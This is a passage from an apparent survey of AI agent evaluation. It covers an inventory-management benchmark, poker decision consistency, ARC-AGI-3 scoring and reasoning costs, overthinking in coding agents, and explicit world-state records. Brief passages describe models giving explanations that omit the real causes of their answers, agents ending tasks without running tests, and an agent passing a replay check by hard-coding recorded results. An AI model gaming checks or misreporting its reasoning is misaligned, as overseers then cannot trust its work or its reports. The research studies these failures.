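The agent manages stock of a single product for an electronics importer. It starts with 80 units, sells about 20 a week and must minimize total cost over 26 weeks. Shipping by sea has a base price of $4 per unit and takes three weeks by the faster route. Air freight costs $15 per unit and arrives the next week. Each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and each missed sale costs $20. The agent must submit a written explanation with every weekly order.

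Six hidden processes determine what goes wrong:

| Process | Example of trouble | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A promotion raises sales for four weeks | Noisy sales figures and a forecast |
| Supplier | The cheapest supplier ships nothing | A scorecard one grade better than the truth |
| Freight market | Rates rise to four times normal | A noisy price index |
| Port | Congestion holds every shipment for an extra week | Waiting times for ships |
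| Quality | About 6% of arriving units are defective | An inspection result: accept, marginal or reject |
| Canal | A closure delays ships and then diverts them | Ship counts that look the same in a false alarm's first week |

The agent can pay $30 for a briefing on the true state of the canal, $25 for an audit of the supplier, or $40 to have a batch inspected for defects. It can also lock in the current freight rate for several weeks.

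The agent's actions do not affect the hidden processes. If the canal closes in week 4 of a scenario, it closes that week for every agent, and every agent receives the same noisy signals. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 scenarios: 12 with short, separate shocks, 15 with long port congestion during a rise in demand, and 23 with at least three problems at once.

### The floor, the reference and the skill score

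Deb and Krishnan compare each agent with two policies over the same 26 weeks. The *floor* ignores every symptom. It always uses the same route and supplier, and each week it orders enough to bring the stock on hand and in transit up to a fixed level of about 93 units. This covers four weeks of average demand plus a safety margin (4 × 20 + 1.67 × 4 × √4).

The *reference* policy receives the same observations as the agent and never sees the hidden state. It keeps a belief state like the one in Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor, with a probability for each possible condition of the port, the canal and so on. The six processes are independent, so it can update six small sets of probabilities exactly. Each week it draws about 200 possible futures from these beliefs, works out the cost of each action on a short list in each future, and takes the action that is cheapest overall. Because the draws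 are random, Deb and Krishnan average the policy's cost over 20 runs.

The *skill score* places the agent's cost between the two:

skill = (floor cost − agent cost) ÷ (floor cost − reference cost)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the floor costs $10,000 and the reference policy costs $6,000. An agent that spends $8,000 saves half of the $4,000 difference and scores 0.5. An agent that spends $11,000 scores −0.25, so it would have done better to ignore the symptoms. A run can score above 1 because the reference policy is good but not perfect, and 33 of the 196 scorable runs did.

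Earlier benchmarks often compared agents with a policy that could see hidden information, so an agent's shortfall reflected both the information it lacked and its own mistakes. Hiding that information from the comparison policy as well removes most of the ambiguity.

### Similar diagnoses, different costs

To find out what the agents believed, Deb and Krishnan had another language model read each weekly explanation and list the problems the explanation described as current. An agent counted as detecting a hidden failure if it named the right process at any time after the failure began. The 50 scenarios had 283 failures, and each model ran once on each scenario in July 2026.

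| Model | Failures detected (%) | Average delay (weeks) | Mean skill | Median skill | Scenarios cheaper than the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

The four models detected almost the same share of failures, usually in the week the failures began, but their costs differed greatly. The two that on average fell below the floor named problems slightly faster than the two that beat it.

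Grok 4.5 failed more clearly, since its costs were higher than the floor's in most scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the floor in 28 scenarios and has a positive median, so a minority of very bad scores pulled its mean below zero. The formula makes such scores more likely when the floor and the reference cost nearly the same. If they cost $10,000 and $9,500, an agent that spends $11,000 scores −2. Deb and Krishnan flag three scenarios where the two costs differ by less than $700 but keep them in the averages.

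### Doing too little and paying too much

Claude Sonnet 5 did too little in a scenario with port congestion from week 17 to week 24. It noticed the congestion building in week 16 and skipped its sea order, planning to wait until conditions improved. By week 22, it had been out of stock for two weeks. It still ordered nothing, because it counted 104 units in transit as four to five weeks of supply, even though the congestion it had diagnosed was delaying them. It ended four weeks in a row with no stock, which cost $660 to $823 a week. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived after the congestion cleared.

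When the canal closed for weeks 4 and 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the closure at once but paid too much in response. Within two weeks, it had fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flown in units and ordered 80 more by sea, on top of 117 already in transit. It went on paying for the stock after the canal reopened, and it finished with a skill score of −1.45.

After diagnosing a problem correctly, an agent still has to decide how much protection to buy. Flying in a unit for $15 to avoid a $20 loss pays only if the chance of otherwise missing that sale is above 75%, leaving aside any later use of the unit. An agent that knows the canal is closed but overestimates the risk of running out will buy too much.

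Claude Sonnet 5 made this error too. In each of the nine scenarios where it did worse than the floor, it spent more on air freight than the difference between its cost and the floor's. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so the model was mostly overreacting to real problems.

Deb and Krishnan also fault GPT-5.4 for using protective measures too little. For instance, in 63% of the scenarios with serious quality problems, it named the problems but never ordered an inspection. But the listed costs suggest it was often right not to. A batch of 20 units with 6% defects contains 1.2 defective units on average, and an inspection recovers about 70% of them, or 0.84 of a unit. Each recovered unit saves $15 in rework and at most $20 in missed sales, so the inspection saves at most about $29 and costs $40. GPT-5.4 also had the highest skill score, so failing to use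 every available measure seems a poor sign of the knowing-doing gap.

### Shortages after a correct diagnosis

Deb and Krishnan calculate a *knowing-doing rate*, which is how often an agent runs short of stock in weeks when it has correctly named a current problem. In the scenarios with long port congestion, the rate was 34% to 43%, depending on the model. Across all scenarios, it was highest for Claude Sonnet 5 (34%) and lowest for Grok 4.5 (24%), although Claude had a much better skill score. An agent can keep its rate low by buying far more stock than it needs.

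The rate also depends on how severe each week's problems are. Every model ran short more often in troubled weeks that it diagnosed than in those it missed (26% versus 14% for GPT-5.4). Problems severe enough to notice are also more likely to cause shortages. Sea freight takes at least three weeks, so a shortage may result from an order that the agent placed before the problem existed. The skill score is better evidence, and Deb and Krishnan acknowledge these limitations and don't use the rate to rank the models.

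### How much the agents really knew

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed at this task mainly in choosing actions, not in working out the hidden state. That conclusion depends on what counts as a diagnosis. The grader gives credit for naming a process, and reporting a symptom as a current problem is enough. An agent that writes that a 16-day wait at the port has delayed its shipments is credited with diagnosing port trouble, even if it doesn't know how long the trouble will last.

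The reference policy accounts for how long congestion is likely to last because it is calculated from the true probabilities of each change. Congestion continues from one week to the next with probability 0.85, so a newly congested port has a 0.85³ ≈ 61% chance of staying congested for at least three more weeks. The agent's instructions describe congestion but don't give this probability. If the agent assumed it was 0.5, it would put the chance at 12.5% and might sensibly wait before ordering. Its mistake would then be misjudging how long the congestion would last rather than failing to act on a correct belief.

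This difference weakens comparisons with the reference more than comparisons with the floor. The floor doesn't require knowing how disruptions develop, and the agents' instructions included nearly all the information it does use. Wrong guesses about the probabilities may explain why some responses were so expensive. But an agent that doesn't know how long a closure will last can still keep ordering as usual, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have scored higher on average by doing so.

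The detection figures also leave out false alarms, so an agent that named all six problems every week would be credited with detecting every failure without delay. The two lowest-scoring models named problems fastest, which could mean they noticed trouble sooner or reported it too readily. Frequent false alarms would also lead an agent to overspend on protection. The check on Claude Sonnet 5's air orders makes this unlikely for that model, but Deb and Krishnan don't report the same check for the other two.

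The agents detected 84% to 88% of failures at some point, but their diagnosis was less consistent than those figures suggest. In weeks with real problems, they named at least one current problem 69% to 80% of the time.

A direct test would give the agents the true probabilities, or the reference policy's beliefs for each week, and leave the rest of the task unchanged. If their costs fell close to the reference policy's, that would mean they had mostly lacked knowledge, whereas costs that stayed high would mean they used knowledge badly even when they had what they needed.

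### From reasoning to decision to action

Agents might also fail to carry out decisions they have stated. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had three models play simulated Texas Hold'em poker and checked separately whether each decision followed from the model's reasoning and whether the model carried it out.

The models nearly always did what they had said they would do. When they had to state their decision on a separate line, their action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program instead inferred the decision by searching the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the rates were 26% for Claude and 22% for Gemini. Reasoning often mentions several possible actions, and the program picked the wrong one. Studies that infer decisions from free text can therefore greatly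 exaggerate how often models act against their own decisions.

The step from reasoning to decision was weaker. In a further test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its *equity* (its estimated chance of winning), the *pot odds* (the price of staying in as a share of the pot after paying it), a rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet). In one hand, the model gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. Under the rule, it should have raised, but it called because it considered the hand "marginal".

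Wang could fully analyse 653 decisions that differed from the reference action. Of these, 37.8% involved a poor estimate of equity and 28.8% were close calls. In the other 33.4%, or 218 decisions, the model broke the rule it had just written down. All but one of these decisions were more cautious than the rule. If the model had merely been bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions.

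Wang then told the model to apply the rule mechanically, without adding its own doubts about the hand. Violations fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so changing the prompt can fix part of the problem. The problem also varies by model. Only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors were of this kind, and about half came from poor estimates.

The rule is a crude guide to poker. Raising every time the chance of winning exceeds the price is not always wise, and a cautious call may sometimes be better. As with Gemma2 and the familiar buttons, the model contradicted a rule it had been told to follow, but that doesn't prove the action was bad.

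Under Wang's distinction, neither the bandit study nor STOCKTAKE shows that agents fail to carry out their decisions, because neither records the decision separately from the belief and the action. The bandit study compared the values a model calculated with the button it pressed, and STOCKTAKE compares the problem an agent names with the cost of its orders. In both, the models may have gone wrong when they turned a correct belief into a choice. In STOCKTAKE, that step involves weighing several costs and probabilities, and an agent could run code to do this instead of calculating unaided.

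### Whether stated reasons drive the action

All of this evidence relies on what models write, and a written reason may not be the real cause of an action. Wang cites a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts. They found that the cues changed models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. In STOCKTAKE, the agent submits its explanation and its order together, so the explanation may justify an order the model had already chosen for other reasons.

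Models may also know things that they don't write down. Some researchers look for this knowledge by training a simple classifier to predict a particular fact from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Deb and Krishnan describe two such studies from 2026. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu found that models playing strategic games often had accurate internal beliefs about their opponent, but they seldom expressed these beliefs, which were only weakly connected to their actions. Cheng and colleagues studied decisions about whether to use a tool. They could read from the activations both whether the model represented a tool as necessary and whether it would use one, but the two signals diverged in the network's later layers.

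In these results, a similar mismatch appears inside the model, which suggests that unreliable explanations don't fully explain the gap. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because a classifier can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses.

Changing the stated belief and checking whether the action changes would give stronger evidence. Wang notes that Lanham and colleagues did something similar in 2023 by shortening a model's reasoning, rewording it or inserting mistakes into it. In STOCKTAKE, researchers could change "the port is congested" to "the port is clear" before the model chose how much to order. If the order stayed the same, the written diagnosis probably didn't determine it.

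## What reasoning and actions cost

An agent that acts correctly on a sound diagnosis may still have taken more actions than the task needed, reasoned for longer than the decision justified, or taken so long to reason that the environment changed in the meantime.

### Trading actions, reasoning and time

Suppose an agent takes *N* actions to finish a task. Each action costs *c* in the environment, for instance a wasted move or a burner lit by mistake. Choosing the action takes *r* tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at a price of *p* each. It also takes *t* seconds, during which the unsolved problem causes a loss of *d* per second. The total cost is

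*N* × (*c* + *p* × *r* + *d* × *t*)

More reasoning raises *r* and *t*, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers *N* or helps the agent avoid actions with a high *c*.

Suppose an agent in a kitchen doesn't know which of four unlabelled knobs controls the burner under a pan. Trying them in random order takes 2.5 attempts on average, at two seconds each, and may light other burners. The agent could instead work out the right knob in 20 seconds from the hob's manual, which is in its context. It should take the 20 seconds if the pan is only keeping soup too warm, but start turning knobs if the pan contains oil that will catch fire in 15 seconds.

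Benchmarks differ in which of these costs they count. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark whose games GPT-5.5 mistook for Breakout and Flood-It. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report, describes games played on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so playing slowly carries no penalty. The model's prompt includes the lines "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." but not the rules or what counts as winning.

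Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that a player might clear it by luck, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only basic ideas that people share, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public and serve as a demonstration. Official scores come from 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test models through their providers' servers. The other 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

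About ten members of the public tried each game in person, without instructions, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed it, which is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person does much worse. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players completed the easiest game, but only two of 14 completed one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

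### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The score, *Relative Human Action Efficiency* (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the testers who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent completes the level in *a* actions, then

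level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent scores 0 on a level it doesn't complete. If the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent completes the level in 40, it scores (20 ÷ 40)² = 0.25. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considered a score of 0.5 too generous for such an inefficient solution.

Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

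For example, an agent plays a game of five levels, each with a baseline of 20. It clears the first two in 20 actions each and the next two in 40 each, and it fails the last. Its game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.32

The agent has completed most of the game but earned less than a third of the credit. That is below the limit for four completed levels, which is 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67, so the limit has no effect here.

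The scoring baseline and the limit on each level's score both changed in April 2026. Until then, the baseline was the second-best tester's result on each level, and no level could score above 1. ARC Prize found that an unlucky early choice on at least one level made the shortest route impossible, so a baseline set by one very fast player partly rewarded luck. The old limit also meant that a player who missed the baseline on one level finished below 100%, even after easily beating it on all the others. The new limit lets strong levels make up for a weak one. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

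The text of *ARC-AGI-3* caps the level score at 115%, but its equation caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a score of 132%. This discrepancy could affect only players who beat the baseline.

The baseline is also demanding because it leaves out the many testers who failed the level. An agent that matches it plays as efficiently as the median successful tester.

### Scores under the standard harness

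ARC Prize uses its *standard harness* to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. Models can carry forward only the notes they write in their replies. The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | RHAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
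| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of four models at launch. Claude Opus 5's score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which says there was time to test the model only at high reasoning effort, not at the maximum. The December scores are those ARC Prize released on 4 December, as reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 100% for GPT-6.2, but that model reached it in a harness that keeps the model's private reasoning between moves.

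Agents that play quite differently can get the same score. An agent would score about 63% if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline. It could also score 63% if it matched the baseline on most levels but never finished the last ones.

### Reasoning and domain knowledge

To explain why models did so badly, the launch report, *ARC-AGI-3*, argued that reasoning models can automate work in a domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. The report took this to suggest that a model's ability to reason, unlike a person's, is tied to its knowledge.

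Researchers built a harness around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. In early tests, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, while in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The model could play well when people had supplied a suitable strategy, but the strategy did not carry over to every game.

Nine months later, a model scored 81.2% without being given a strategy, on games whose designers had tried to make prior knowledge useless. These scores show that language models can learn an unfamiliar game from its responses alone, but not whether the models reason more generally or have learned a great deal about this kind of game. Companies could generate thousands of similar games and train models on them, and ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier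 benchmarks.

A test on other games gives some support to the second explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 improved on Claude Opus 4.8 far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on genre-specific data, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

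Specialised preparation works. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, Faisal reports, after winning the preview competition a year earlier with 12.58%. A high score is therefore possible without general reasoning if the builders know what kind of game is coming. Testing the launch report's claim properly would require a kind of environment that no company had trained on, and outsiders can't check what companies have trained on.

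### Why more reasoning cost less

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives ARC Prize's results for the standard harness.

| Reasoning effort | RHAE (%) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 |

From medium to maximum effort, the score rose by 24.1 points and the cost fell by 46%. The cost probably fell because the model needed fewer actions. Each action requires another call to the model, which has to read the current frame and its notes before reasoning. In an invented example, reading costs 4 cents per action, and reasoning costs 1 cent at medium effort and 2.5 cents at maximum. A run of 1,000 actions at medium effort costs $50, while a run of 400 actions at maximum costs $26.

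ARC Prize's rule for stopping hopeless runs strengthens the effect. It ends a run once the agent has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level, when completing it would earn only 4% credit. The next table applies this rule to a game of five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions.

| Run | Actions | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the first level | 100 | 0% |
| Clears four levels in 30 actions each, then fails the fifth | 220 | 30% |
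| Clears all five levels in 20 actions each | 100 | 100% |

An agent that only half understands the game costs the most to run. This may be why low effort cost less than medium effort, since it scored only 17.5% and more of its runs probably ended early.

The explanation is an inference, because ARC Prize didn't publish action counts for the standard harness. Its results in the harness that keeps private reasoning support the explanation. Scores there were between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, so few runs can have ended early, and maximum effort was still the cheapest ($17,332, compared with $23,457 for none). At maximum effort, the model used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

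Before the launch, ARC Prize expected an AI that solved a game to need many more actions than a person. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Reasoning that helps a model understand the game a few moves sooner can therefore save many later moves.

The model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Low effort may have scored worse mainly because the standard harness discards private reasoning after each move. Without private reasoning, the model may do its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. In the harness that keeps private reasoning, low effort scored slightly higher than no reasoning.

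Even the cheapest of the standard runs cost an average of about $475 per game over the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses.

### Overthinking in coding agents

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. It studied 4,018 runs in which agents tried to fix real bugs from open-source software projects. It defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should have interacted with the environment. Another language model read each run and scored it for overthinking from 0 to 10.

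They found three patterns of overthinking. In *analysis paralysis*, the agent keeps planning and hardly acts. In *rogue actions*, it issues several actions at once without waiting to see the result of the first. In *premature disengagement*, it ends the task without running the tests because it predicts that its fix will work. In all three, the model relies on its own expectations instead of observing what happens. Agents fixed fewer bugs in runs with higher overthinking scores, and reasoning models overthought more than other models did.

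More reasoning effort didn't necessarily make the agents worse. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the bugs at high effort, for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. The low-effort runs also had higher overthinking scores on average. Overthinking here depends on what the reasoning replaces, and a model can replace a test run with a short guess as easily as with a long argument.

As a remedy, Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score. This approach solved 27.3% of the bugs for $800. They describe this as almost 30% better performance at 43% lower cost, but the improvement is relative to a single low-effort run, while the saving is relative to a high-effort run. Compared with the high-effort run, the approach cost $600 less and its solve rate was 1.8 percentage points lower.

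Overthinking is correlated with failure but may not cause it. A hard bug can lead to both long deliberation and failure, in which case deliberating less would not fix the bug. Choosing between two runs on the same bug partly addresses this problem, because the difficulty is the same for both.

Like o1, GPT-6 Astra did better at its highest effort than at low effort, but o1's high-effort runs cost 3.5 times as much as its low-effort runs, while Astra's cost less. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A coding agent decides when to stop, so a bad run can be short and cheap. In ARC-AGI-3, a confused agent keeps making moves, which add to the cost, until it reaches the limit. The game also prevents premature disengagement, because it doesn't accept a model's prediction that it has won. Astra's scores therefore don't show that newer models have stopped skipping observations in coding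 work. A direct comparison would score Astra's coding runs by the 2025 method at each effort setting.

### When the environment does not wait

ARC-AGI-3 and software repositories mostly don't change while a model reasons. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in three games that keep running while the agent reasons. The player crosses a road full of cars in *Freeway*, steers a growing snake towards food in *Snake*, and shares a kitchen with a partner who keeps working in *Overcooked*.

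The game advanced one step each time the model had produced a set number of tokens, so that the results would not depend on hardware speed. This number ranged from 32,000 under the least time pressure to 4,000 under the most. A model that reasons for 24,000 tokens can respond within a single step at the 32,000-token setting. At the 4,000-token setting, the game advances six steps before the model acts on its observation. In *Freeway*, a gap in that observation may now contain a car.

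Wen and colleagues compared a *reactive* agent, which had to answer within one step, with a *planning* agent, which could reason over several. The reactive agent made short-sighted moves as the games became harder, and the planning agent acted too late as time pressure rose. Their own design, AgileThinker, runs a slow planning process alongside a fast reactive one, which chooses each move and can read the unfinished plan. AgileThinker did better than either agent alone when the games were hard and time was short.

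Froger and colleagues found a similar effect in *Gaia2*'s simulated phone environment. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks.

These studies tested models from 2025. A newer model may need fewer tokens for the same decision, which would shorten the delay, but raising a model's effort setting to get a better decision can still lengthen it. ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure the effect of this delay because the games don't advance until the agent acts.

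### When to reason and when to look

Longer reasoning helps most when the agent already has the facts it needs and the hard part is combining them. Once a player knows which moves turn a shape and which push it, it can plan the shortest route before making a move. Longer reasoning is also worthwhile when an action uses a lot of time or resources or is hard to undo, as long as the situation will not get worse while the agent reasons.

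Reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. A coding agent that needs to know whether a function returns text or a number can reason at length about how programmers usually write such functions, but it will still be guessing. It can find out with one command that prints the function. Self-review lowered scores in Jiang and colleagues' tests because it also could not supply missing facts.

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent often has to act to get information, because it can learn the rules only by making moves, and every move counts against its score. Reasoning can reduce the number of moves by picking the most informative ones. If an agent has eight equally likely theories about what a key does, ruling them out one at a time may take seven moves. If each move rules out half of the remaining theories, three moves are enough. The extra reasoning can save up to four moves, but the agent still has to make the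 other three and look at the results.

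## Keeping an explicit record of the world

After an agent acts and observes the result, it still has to keep what it learned. In the basic loop, the result stays in the context as an old message, which the agent may overlook or mistake for the current state. An *explicit world state* is a record of the environment's current state that the agent or its harness keeps outside the model's weights and updates as the agent acts. It can be a written summary, a table of beliefs, or a program that predicts what each action will do.

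### Three records of one hob

In an invented example, a pan of oil is on the back burner of a stove and a kettle is on the front burner. Both burners are lit. The pan heats up by 2°C a minute over a flame and cools by 4°C a minute without one. At 12:00 the agent turns off knob 1, thinking that this knob controls the back burner, but it controls the front one. The agent finds its mistake and turns off knob 2 at 12:03. It then leaves the room, and at 12:05 a person relights the back burner.

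| Time | Event | Written summary | Table of beliefs | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Pan at 180°C; agent turns off knob 1 | The back burner is off and the pan is cooling | Back burner: off. Basis: knob 1. Checked: never | Predicts 172°C at 12:02 |
| 12:02 | Sensor reads 184°C | The back burner is off but the pan is still hot | Back burner: in doubt. Basis: pan getting hotter. Checked: 12:02 | 12°C too low, so the agent changes the rule: knob 2 controls the back burner |
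| 12:03 | Agent turns off knob 2 and sees the flame go out | The back burner is off | Back burner: off. Basis: seen. Checked: 12:03 | Predicts 158°C at 12:10 |
| 12:05 | Person relights the burner | No change, now false | No change, now false | No change, now false |

The agent rewrites the summary at each turn and includes whatever it judges worth recording. The model catches an error only if it notices that a new observation conflicts with the summary. At 12:02 the agent interprets the high reading to fit its earlier account, and the summary would have stayed wrong if the agent had kept no other record.

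Each row of the table has one fact, the basis for it and the time of the last check. The agent changes only the rows that an observation affects. A harness can apply simple rules to the rows, such as flagging any fact that the agent has inferred but never seen, or any that it last checked more than five minutes ago. These rules catch only the kinds of error that someone anticipated.

The program contains general rules as well as the current state. When it makes a false prediction, the agent has a specific number to explain. After changing a rule, the agent can replay the whole morning through the program to check whether the new version fits every reading so far. With knob 2 assigned to the back burner, the program correctly predicts 184°C at 12:02.

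All three records become outdated at 12:05, but the agent can't tell until it looks again. When it returns at 12:10, the sensor reads 188°C and the program's value is 30°C too low. This time the error is in the recorded state rather than the rules. An agent that assumed nothing changes without its own action would look for a fault in a correct rule.

### Comparing the state with the goal

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) tests a very short written summary. The paper argues that ReAct agents focus on the next action and often lose track of their situation. In one household task, a ReAct agent looking for a bar of soap took a bottle of soap out of cabinet 1, put it back, and then planned to search cabinet 1 again.

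ReflAct changes the instruction so that, before each action, the model must "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". A ReAct agent might write that it has found a spray bottle and must now take it. A ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2 and has found a spray bottle, which brings it closer to putting one on the toilet. Because the agent reflects again at every step, it can correct mistakes that failed actions reveal. One agent tried to cool a lettuce with the fridge while standing at the countertop, and nothing happened. In its next reflection, it noted that it had to be at the fridge, so it went there and succeeded.

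The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with ReAct and with ReflAct. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments, and Jericho is the set of old text adventures on which Cui and colleagues tested newer models.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 93.3 | 55.9 → 57.8 | 20.0 → 35.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0 → 66.4 | 37.0 → 37.0 | 15.0 → 20.0 |
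| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 → 83.6 | 53.1 → 58.8 | 10.0 → 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 → 60.5 | 27.5 → 33.2 | 0.0 → 10.0 |

Kim and colleagues report average relative gains over ReAct of 27.7% overall and 36.4% in ALFWorld, across four models. The smallest model accounts for most of the ALFWorld average because its success rate doubled. The other three improved by 3%, 10% and 25%, or about 13% on average. Llama 70B completed three more of the 134 tasks. A bigger model may already keep track of where it is and what it is holding without a reminder, but GPT-4o completed 11 more tasks with one, which suggests that this was not always so in 2024.

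When Kim and colleagues had Llama 8B state its current situation or its goal without relating the two, it did worse than with ReAct. Replacing the model's reasoning with a separately trained model's descriptions of the state also lowered its score. ReflAct's gain seems to come from making the model compare its state with its goal, although the prompt also included a worked example rewritten in the new style, which may have contributed.

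### Beliefs in rows

A table goes further by separating what an agent has seen from what it has inferred. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023), an early experiment with explicit beliefs, Huao Li and colleagues had teams of three language-model agents find and defuse bombs in a text game. Each agent saw only part of the map and had only some of the tools. The agents lost track of long histories and based plans on false beliefs about the game. When each agent kept a written statement of its beliefs and updated it during the game, the teams did better and the agents judged more accurately what their teammates knew. The beliefs were in text rather than a strict table, and the models of 2023 were much weaker than current ones, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

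More recent agents also record their theories about how the environment works. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry for ARC-AGI-3 that tests a hypothesis with a short series of moves. It records the result as a confirmed rule or a ruled-out hypothesis, in files that persist when the context fills up and the harness starts a new one. A list of ruled-out hypotheses might have helped GPT-5.5 when it mistook a game about mirrors for Tetris, then Frogger, then Pong.

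The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-weight model on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes this to a combination of many design and training choices, so the score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

An agent can rule out a hypothesis too early, as with the ban on fusing gems in *GemForge*, so entries that reject a hypothesis also need a link to their evidence.

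### A program that predicts each move

A program is the most demanding record to keep. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built an agent that writes a Python simulation of each game while playing it. The simulation has to reconstruct a level's starting position, calculate what each action does and draw the resulting 64 by 64 grid. The agent also writes a planner that searches the simulation for a series of moves that completes the level.

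The agent can find errors in its program in two ways. After every change to the program, it is supposed to replay all its recorded moves in the simulation and compare the results, cell by cell, with what it saw. Another tool carries out a plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the real grid differs from the predicted one, so the agent loses one move to a wrong rule instead of twenty.

An agent can pass a replay check by hard-coding recorded results, even unintentionally. In the hob example, it could add a line to the program that sets the pan to 184°C at 12:02. The program would then match the record but be useless for predicting anything else. Rodionov therefore also had the harness regularly prompt the agent to simplify its program by replacing special cases with general rules.

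The agent, using GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. The design combined a program, simplification and checking, so the result cannot show which of them mattered.

### Taking the program apart

In July 2026, Rodionov completed a follow-up study that added these parts one at a time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models …?* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of a simpler agent:

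- The *textual* version keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The *executable* version must also maintain a program that simulates the game, in any form it likes.
- The *simplification* version adds the prompts to simplify the program.
- The *verification* version adds the replay checks, along with templates that fix the program's structure and tools for finding mismatches.

All four versions ran in Codex and could use Python, so the textual agent could write short, throwaway scripts but didn't have to maintain a simulation. The table gives each version's human-relative action efficiency on the 25 public games. The figures in brackets show token use in millions, with cheaper input tokens converted to their equivalent in output tokens by price.

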